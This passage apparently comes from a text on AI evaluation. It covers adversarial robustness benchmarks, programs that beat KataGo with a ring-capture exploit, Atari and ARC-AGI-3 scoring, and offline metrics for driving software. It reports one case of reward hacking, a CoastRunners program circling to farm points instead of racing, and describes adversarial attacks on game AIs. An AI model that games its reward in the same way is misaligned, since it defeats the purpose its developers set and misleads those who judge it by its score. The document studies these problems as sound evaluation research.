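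| Images | Highest robust accuracy | Same classifier, unaltered images | Best accuracy of any classifier, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 75.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (changes up to 4/255) | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The most robust classifiers fail on between a quarter and more than half of the altered images, and they also make more mistakes on normal ones. This is partly because the best ordinary classifiers use newer designs, but Bunzel still found the robust ImageNet classifiers 8.5 points less accurate on average than ordinary classifiers of the same designs. The newest classifier in the ranking dates from 2024, so progress may have slowed, or developers may have lost interest in the ranking.

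### Weak players who beat a superhuman program

Go programs seem more likely than image classifiers to withstand an opponent who adapts, because they train against an opponent from the start. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It also searches ahead before each move, and it plays better the more positions it examines. Researchers estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move.

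Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position but did not use its weights directly. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the program began to win.

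The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule about when KataGo may pass, which blocked this tactic, and trained another attacker. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

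This second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

A program that beats KataGo might just be better at Go, so the researchers also tested their attackers against people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both attackers. The ring-building attacker then played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and finished at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. The comparison isn't perfect, because the attacker still predicted its human opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo. But a program that loses to beginners and beats KataGo must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

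People can exploit this weakness too. A strong Go player on the team studied the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Several other Go programs share the weakness.

### Whether the defences held

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against that version, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

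Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

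| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used some version of the ring. Another attacker found a new trick that got the December 2023 version to give away two stones at a bad moment, and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

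The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker trained from an early starting point beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 positions, but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one attacker takes much less computing than finding it. Over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. They therefore think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually produce a robust Go program, though probably not without ways of finding attacks that use less computing. The results don't cover versions of KataGo from after May 2024.

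### When there is no opponent

A wildlife camera has no opponents, and neither do many other systems. If a share $q$ of a system's cases comes from people who can always make it fail, and its error rate on the rest is $R$, its overall error rate is

$$(1-q)R + q.$$

If a system fails on 1% of normal cases and on every attack, its overall error rate is 1.1% when one case in 1,000 is an attack, so the average score is a good guide. The overall rate rises to 10.9% when one case in ten is an attack.

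KataGo's history supports this reply. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before they trained a program to look for weaknesses. For someone who wanted a practice partner, KataGo's record against normal opponents was a fair guide to how well it would play.

But a weakness that rarely causes failures by accident can cause them often once somebody benefits from it. After the attack became public, other people used it to beat several leading Go programs. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues describe, senders change a message only when they gain more than they lose by it. An evaluator can use the same condition to help decide whether the average score is enough. It probably is for a program that sorts holiday photographs. If a website uses the same program to block forbidden pictures, people have a reason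 to find its mistakes and can share what works. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives a similar example from banking, where fraudsters discover that large transactions attract attention and switch to frequent small ones.

The harm from each failure also matters. One successful attack in 1,000 cases hardly changes an error rate, but it may be unacceptable if it empties a customer's account.

### Why a fixed set of attacks is another benchmark

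An evaluator could collect known attacks and measure how many a system withstands. This is useful for finding old weaknesses, but developers can train against the collection, and the score then measures resistance only to those attacks. After Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, KataGo beat all eight earlier attackers almost every time. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a benchmark made of those attackers, but a ninth attacker won 42% of games against it.

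The choice of attacks also affects the scores of image classifiers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for RobustBench classifiers on the same 1,000 ImageNet images under two attacks. Under the weaker attack, one classifier scored 48.4% and another scored 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, they scored 42.4% and 43.1%, so the first one's lead disappeared.

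AutoAttack can miss weaknesses too. A CIFAR-10 classifier called MeanSparse, which adds a component to an existing network, had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that component lowered this to 73.10%, and MeanSparse lost first place. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack lowered its score from 44.78% to 42.25%, according to RobustBench, which lists both the standard result and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The 62.1% for ImageNet in the table above is also for a MeanSparse classifier and was measured only with AutoAttack, so it may be too high.

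*Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers design a defence against particular attacks, others break it with a new attack, and the next defence responds to that one. An attacker needs only one method that works, while the defender has to stop all of them. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker used the wrong method or gave up too soon. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove mathematically that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but an attacker may make a larger change or a different kind of change.

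A better test gives new attackers access to the finished system, tells them how its defences work and lets them adapt. The evaluator should report how often the attackers succeeded and how much access, time and computing they had. Tseng and colleagues, for example, report that the attacker with the 81% win rate needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. If attackers with that budget had failed, the result would have supported a claim about attackers with similar resources and methods, but not about those with more.

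## Interpreting game scores

Researchers could test KataGo against thousands of attacking games because a game of Go takes few resources to run and the rules determine who won. Most games share these advantages, and the software keeps score and restarts as often as the tester likes. After 10,000 games, the margin of error on a win rate is at most one percentage point.

A game score, however precise, measures performance at one game under one set of conditions. Playing more rounds under those conditions doesn't show whether the program would beat people on equal terms, or how it would do on a level it has never played.

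### Atari and the human baseline

Many researchers use the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs several dozen games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. A program receives the screen image and chooses joystick moves. A good result might be 20 points in one game and 20,000 in another, so researchers convert points to a common scale. If $a$ is the program's score, $r$ the score from pressing buttons at random and $h$ a person's score, the human-normalised score is

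$$100\% \times \frac{a-r}{h-r}.$$

Game scores can be put on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human player gets 100%. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) used this scale for DQN, a neural network that learned 49 Atari games. The human scores came from a professional games tester, who practiced each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes each. The table shows five of the games, from both ends of DQN's range of scores.

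| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 3% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

For Breakout, the calculation is (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), which means DQN's lead over random play was about 13.3 times the human tester's. DQN's mean score across the five games is 776%, although it did far worse than the tester in three of them. Video Pinball contributes most to the mean, partly because the tester scored barely more than random play, which makes the denominator small.

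The median of the five is 13%, which is closer to the truth here, but a median hides failures too. On a set of 57 games, a program could drop to zero on its 28 worst games without changing its median, so readers need the score for every game.

### Memorised moves

In the original Atari software, the same moves from the same start always produced the same game, so a program could score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues demonstrate this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) with a program called the Brute, which searches for a sequence that earns many points and then repeats it. Programs of this kind had matched the best scores of their time without using any information from the screen.

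Machado and colleagues' remedy is "sticky actions", where at each step the game software has some probability of repeating the program's previous move instead of making the new one. If that probability is 25%, a memorised plan that changes direction 20 times has only a 0.3% chance of running exactly as memorised. A program that responds to what is on the screen can correct for a repeated move.

*Dopamine* (2018) compared DQN and its successor Rainbow with and without sticky actions. Scores usually fell with them, so the old scores were too high for both programs. Rainbow still scored higher than DQN, so the conclusion that it learned better still held.

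### Which humans count as "human"

In 2020, a DeepMind program called Agent57 beat the human baseline in all of the usual 57 Atari games, and its developers and others described such results as superhuman. Two papers dispute that term. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) treats the usual baseline as beginner level and proposes using human world records instead. With the usual baseline set at 100%, the program Rainbow had a median score of 200% and a mean of 800%, but most world records are far higher. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) makes the same objection to later programs, including those that beat the usual baseline in every game.

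In Breakout, DQN's normalized score depends heavily on which human score the formula uses. It is 1,327% with the tester's 31.8 points, but 46% with 864, the highest possible score, which people have reached.

*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counts how many human records a program breaks. Its own program broke 22 of 57, with a mean human-normalised score above 9,000%. The best humans were still ahead in most of the games, which a reader could not easily tell from the mean alone.

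World records are a harsh standard, though. Enthusiasts set them after years of practice, some in sessions lasting many hours, while researchers commonly stop a program after 30 minutes of play. "Superhuman" could mean either "better than a tester with two hours' practice in every game" or "better than the best human in 22 games", both of which are clear claims with evidence behind them.

### Matches against professionals

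A direct match between a program and a person avoids the problem of choosing a baseline, but the two may not be playing under the same conditions. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players of StarCraft II, a real-time war game, 5–0 each. All the games used one map and one of the game's three armies. AlphaStar received information about everything visible on the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera to see different parts of it. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents, but in short bursts it exceeded 1,000 and acted more precisely than a person could. DeepMind also used a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so the players couldn't learn from one game to the next.

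These results support the claim that AlphaStar could beat professionals under those conditions, but they don't show how much of its advantage came from strategy and how much from its speed and view of the map. One of the professionals then won a live game against a version that had to use a camera. That version had trained for less time, so its loss doesn't isolate the effect of the camera.

DeepMind addressed most of this in a second test, which Vinyals and colleagues (2019) describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar now used a camera view, could make at most 22 actions in five seconds, and played all three armies on the public game server. It ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. This result is much better evidence of strategic skill, although AlphaStar's opponents didn't know whom they were playing and had little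 chance to look for weaknesses.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls a "hero" with special abilities. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes and excluded some items and abilities. The program received the game's state as numbers instead of reading it from the screen, and reacted in about 0.2 seconds on average. The limit on heroes excluded most of the combinations that a professional team has to master, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI Five could beat champions at the full game.

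Two wins are also a small sample, since a given team would win 2–0 a quarter of the time if the two sides were evenly matched. OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for several days. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams beat it. The large sample firmly establishes that it was stronger than nearly all the teams it met under those rules.

### Levels the program has not seen

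People who master one level of a platform game can usually make progress on the next. OpenAI researchers built CoinRun to test whether programs can too, and described it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching obstacles or monsters. Software generates each level from a number, so testers can make as many levels as they want and set some aside for the test.

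Researchers trained programs on sets of 100 to 16,000 game levels, then tested them on new levels. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the programs did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones. A gap remained even with 16,000 training levels.

The same group's Procgen benchmark (2019) extended the experiment to 16 games. Programs typically needed 500 to 1,000 training levels before they played new levels reasonably well, and as many as 10,000 before they played new levels as well as the ones they had trained on. These programs started with no knowledge of games, so the numbers don't apply to today's language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about games. Testers still need new levels, though, because repeating one level, like repeating an exam question, doesn't show how well a program handles others.

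### Points and purpose

A program can also score well without doing what its developers wanted. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

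The score in CoastRunners did not distinguish collecting points from racing well. The two usually go together for human players, because they want to finish the race. Watching a recording would have revealed the problem, and so would counting finished races.

The fault is harder to notice in CoinRun because the score does match the purpose. A program is rewarded only for taking the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained a program on the usual levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin to random places. The program still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

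In the usual levels, "take the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earn the same reward, so testing on more levels of that kind could not have shown which one the program had learned. The coin's position was a shortcut of the kind that image classifiers use. Langosco and colleagues also counted dying or getting stuck separately from reaching the end without the coin. A single failure rate would not have distinguished a capable program with the wrong target from a clumsy one.

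In a test with moved coins, a program can often get the coin without seeking it out, so its score needs to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program with the standard training took the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline program, used to estimate how often a player gets the coin merely in passing, took it in 55.50%. The researchers suggest that the small difference may come from the trained program's skill at staying alive, since it didn't seek out the coin.

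Varying the training levels helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that programs trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. But the researchers had to suspect that the coin's position mattered before they could know to vary it.

### Chollet's case against skill as a measure of intelligence

Suppose a program plays a game superbly, on new levels and for the right reasons. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this would still not show how intelligent the program is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

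1. With enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task.
2. A high score on the task may therefore reflect the developers' work and the amount of practice, instead of the system's ability to deal with something new.
3. Intelligence is that ability. More exactly, it is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks for which neither it nor its developers prepared.
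4. A test of intelligence must therefore use unfamiliar tasks, allow little practice, and require only knowledge that all the test takers share.

Chollet also gives a mathematical definition. Leaving out its technical parts, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

$$\text{skill reached} \times \frac{\text{difficulty of generalizing}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

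Under Chollet's definition, if two systems reach the same skill at the same task, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent. Chollet measures these quantities by the length of the shortest computer programs that would produce certain results. Nobody can calculate those lengths in general, so his formula is more a guide for designing tests than something a tester can compute.

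OpenAI Five is good evidence that developers can buy skill, since it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota before it faced the team OG. The claim is less convincing outside games. Practice at Dota requires only computing time, but a system that designs drugs has to wait for laboratory results, and no developer could buy 45,000 years' worth of them.

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill is more open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is otherwise sympathetic to Chollet, accepts this efficiency as one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. We also call people intelligent for what they can do with knowledge that took them decades to acquire. A hospital that wants a system to read X-rays needs one that reads them well, however it acquired that skill.

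Giving people and machines the same starting knowledge is also hard. Chollet's tests assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. But an adult who takes the tests has spent decades solving problems, and a language model has trained on much of the web. Nobody knows how to measure both kinds of experience on one scale so that scores can be adjusted for them.

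Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The test taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test with such narrowly defined material risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. This is the museum argument again, and Chollet's premises don't answer it, because they cover what a good test must avoid but not how many kinds of unfamiliar task would be enough.

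Developers may also have trained models specifically to solve these puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation that Chollet co-founded, concedes that this probably happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. A developer can have a model generate and attempt millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. The foundation cites a Google model that used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the test. This shows that the model's training included such puzzles, though how much they raised its score is unknown.

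### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short games that the foundation designed to be unlike existing games and unlike each other. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, with no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player can press a few keys or click a cell, and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation has made 25 of the games public, uses 55 others to test commercial models, and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition.

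The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system takes $a$, the system gets

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for the level, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. Twice as many actions as the baseline earn 25%, and five times as many earn 4%, at which point the foundation stops the attempt. Later levels count more than earlier ones, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

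At the launch, the foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games and that the best AI models scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that these figures are on different scales. The human figure means that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it, while the AI figure is an efficiency score.

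ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the tests used to set the baseline. In San Francisco, 458 members of the public played the games, and no one saw the same game twice. In the 25 public games, which are easier than the others, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The baseline for a level was originally the second-best player's number of actions. ARC Prize later changed it to the median among those who completed the level, which raised scores by about half a percentage point.

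People who failed a level don't affect its baseline, so 100% represents a typical successful player. OpenAI estimates from the published recordings that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. In the forum post *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 accuses the foundation of choosing its measures to guarantee high scores for people and penalize anything that performs worse. The criticism is fair as applied to the headline comparison, though the foundation published the scoring rule and the recordings, so others can check the scores.

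The rule for admitting games will also sometimes let in a game that most people can't finish, because enough testers finish it by luck. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* notes the same problem with the earlier puzzles. If each person has a 10% chance of finishing a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two out of ten will finish it. Since the foundation tried out 414 candidate games, some of the 135 it admitted may be harder for people than the results suggest.

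### One model, two scores

The score also depends on what the test software lets a model remember. In July 2026, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation replied that official scores use one standard approach without company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

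The foundation had reasons to distrust special setups. In an earlier experiment, software that researchers tailored to a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Such a gain reflects the researchers' ingenuity, whereas OpenAI's two settings contain no hints about the games and also apply in its ordinary products.

ARC Prize published results for both setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day OpenAI released the model in September 2026. In the Standard setup, the model has to choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long records. The table shows the scores for each level of reasoning the testers requested.

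| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%, and lists this score beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote says Astra ran in OpenAI's own setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says 99.9% and 7.8% come from different tests, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch report had repeated the comparison. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%, which is still eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's and twice Claude Opus 5's.

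As with scaffolds, a shared setup is fairer for ranking models from different companies. But the Provider Adapter seems closer to equal conditions for comparing a model with people, since a person remembers her earlier thinking from one move to the next. With that setup at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected action counts to keep separating people from machines, and it says Astra has passed human parity by this measure.

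ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It notes that the games are small, have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the open-endedness of the real world. Action counts cover only the experience a player gains inside the game. They omit computing and Astra's training, though the training belongs in the denominator of Chollet's measure of intelligence. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

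Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results*, with entries up to November 20, 2026, lists scores of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't include the setup, but its score for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the newer scores may come from similar conditions. Eight months after its release, the benchmark could barely distinguish the leading models.

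Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games. Some of that gap may come from the setup and the heavy penalty for extra moves, but a buyer who took the puzzle score as a measure of general learning ability would still have badly overestimated how well the model handles an unfamiliar game.

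## Testing driving software on recordings and in simulation

Because a driving mistake can kill someone, developers test driving software on recorded traffic and in simulators before they let it steer a car on the road.

### From sensors to steering

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tests a driving system that works in stages. A laser scanner, or lidar, measures the distance to surfaces around the car. A detector turns these measurements into boxes that mark where other road users are, and a tracker follows the boxes over time to estimate speeds. A planner picks a series of points for the car to drive through, and a controller converts them into steering, acceleration and braking.

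Evaluators can compare the detector's boxes with boxes people have drawn, and the planned path with the path a human driver took. They can also test all the stages together by letting the software drive and recording whether the car arrives without a collision. In some newer systems, a single neural network converts camera images directly into a path or a steering angle, so there are no boxes to score.

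### How average precision treats a missed object

KITTI, an early driving benchmark, has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, according to its page *Object Detection Evaluation*. A detected box counts as correct if it overlaps the labeled box by at least 70% for cars, or 50% for pedestrians and cyclists (*Object Detection Evaluation 2012*). The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

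A detector gives each box a confidence, which works like a spam filter's score. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more of the objects (higher recall) but usually raises more false alarms (lower precision). If $p(r)$ is the precision at recall $r$, average precision is the area under the curve:

$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr.$$

*nuScenes* (2019) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long, from Boston and Singapore. It matches detected objects to labelled ones by the distance between the centres of their boxes instead of by the boxes' overlap, because a pedestrian's box is so small that a slight error in position can leave no overlap. The benchmark averages precision over four maximum distances for a match, from 0.5 to 4 metres, and over ten classes of object. The matching rule can change how detectors rank. For bicycles, one camera-based detector beats two lidar-based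 ones under the distance rule but not under the overlap rule.

The average over classes and distances, mAP, makes up half of the nuScenes Detection Score. The other half comes from five average errors $e_k$ in the position, size, direction, speed and attributes of the objects found:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_k)\bigr)\right].$$

Neither score depends on whether a missed object was in the car's path. If a test set contains 1,000 cars, missing any one of them lowers recall by 0.1 percentage points, whether it is parked far down the street or braking hard just ahead. Pedestrians are a separate class with the same weight in the average as cars, so the penalty for missing one depends on how many the test set contains. That penalty is the same for a pedestrian on a distant pavement as for one in front of the car.

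### Weighting mistakes by their effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, propose judging a detector by how much its mistakes change the car's plan. They trained a planner that gives a probability for each place the car might be over the next few seconds. The planner runs once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the objects $o$ that the detector reported. The score adds up the difference between the two sets of probabilities at each future time $\Delta$:

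$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\bigr).$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position at that time, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A perfect detector scores 0. When the researchers deleted vehicles from the list of objects, the PKL rose most for close or fast ones, while the nuScenes score hardly depended on which ones they deleted. In scenes where PKL and the standard measures differed on which mistakes were worse, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time.

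However, a score like this also depends on the planner, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that such scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. Agreeing with people's judgments is also different from predicting how well a car will drive. Schreier and colleagues tested such predictions by putting 16 detectors, one at a time, into the same driving system and letting it drive 36 routes of about 1.5 km in CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns. They then calculated how strongly each measure of the detector correlated with the driving results.

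| Measure of the detector | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The measures based on the plan did worse than those that ignore it. With only 16 detectors, the differences in the first column could be due to chance, since a correlation of 0.85 has a likely range of about 0.6 to 0.95. The gaps are wider for collisions. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself, and all their results come from one planner. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, because the weighted measure favoured cautious cars that completed less of the route.

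### How small errors grow

Researchers call the comparison of a planned path with a human's recorded path an open-loop test, because the plan never moves the car as it would in a closed-loop test.

In the recorded-path test, every plan starts from where the human driver was. If the software steers slightly too far to the right, the error counts once, and the next test case puts the car back on the recorded path. In a closed-loop test, the car stays where the error left it, perhaps 20 centimetres closer to the kerb, where the recorded drivers seldom went. Software that learned by imitating those drivers has few examples of how to get back, so its next error is likely to be larger and take the car somewhere even less familiar. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, show a planner that closely matches the human's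 path on the recording but drifts off the road once it controls the car.

Suppose driving software makes the right choice 99.9% of the time, once per second, and its errors are independent. A 20-minute drive has 1,200 seconds, so the chance of an error-free drive is

$$0.999^{1200} \approx 30\%.$$

On average, such a drive has 1.2 wrong choices. If the first wrong choice puts the car in a situation where every later choice is wrong too, the chance of an error-free drive is still 30%, but the average number of wrong choices rises to about 500. The software would score 99.9% on a recorded-path test in both cases. Real software falls between the two, because many errors are harmless and it can correct some of the others.

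### How weakly steering error predicts driving

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator. The networks differed in design and in the amount of training data, which ranged from 0.2 to 80 hours. An automated expert that knew the position of everything in the simulation provided the training drives. It also set the speed during the tests, so the networks only had to steer. Each network attempted 25 drives in a town and weather it hadn't trained on.

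The researchers compared the share of drives completed with the average squared steering error on recordings of the expert, for the half of the results with the smallest errors. The correlation was only 0.39. It was 0.54 when the recordings included drives with deliberately disturbed steering, and 0.77 with pictures from two sideways-facing cameras as well as the front one. Both changes add views that a car would have after drifting off course, which a test should include if growing errors are the problem.

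Leaving out the worse half probably lowered the correlations, but a developer usually chooses among the better networks anyway. Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar steering errors. One completed most of its drives, while the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake at a junction hardly affects a steering error averaged over hours of driving.

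Counting how often the steering was off by more than 10% of the correct angle worked better, giving a correlation of 0.64 on the original recordings. But Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, got only 0.56 with this measure when they tested 82 variants of a more recent system on longer routes with more traffic. The correlation for another measure that had done well in 2018 fell from 0.65 to 0.22. They got 0.69 by giving more weight to errors made when the network's output was uncertain. The 82 variants were closely related, and the researchers had weakened many of them by randomly switching off parts of the network, so the exact figures may not hold for independently built systems.

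### Planning without looking at the road

Many developers have tested planners on the nuScenes recordings. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that received data such as the car's speed and past path, but no camera or lidar data. On average, its planned path deviated from the human driver's path about 20% less than those of planners that used these sensors.

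The car's past path came from a human driver and may reveal what the driver did next. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore removed it from the inputs. Their network, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known planners that use cameras, and added a measure of how often a planned path runs into the edge of the road.

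| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Plans that hit another object | Plans that hit the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and the car's motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and the car's motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

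Going straight on scores better than camera-only UniAD on the distance measure, even though it hits the edge of the road more than four times as often. It scores well because 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where keeping the same speed and direction is usually right. The distance measure therefore rewards relying on the car's own motion, a shortcut like those that image classifiers use.

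### Two tests, two rankings

Dauner and colleagues compared planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The planners received accurate maps and the true positions of all objects, so the comparison tested only planning. Each of the 1,118 test cases lasted 15 seconds. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in one closed-loop version and react to the planner's car in the second. All scores range from 0 to 100.

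| Planner | Match with the human's path | Driving, traffic replayed | Driving, traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
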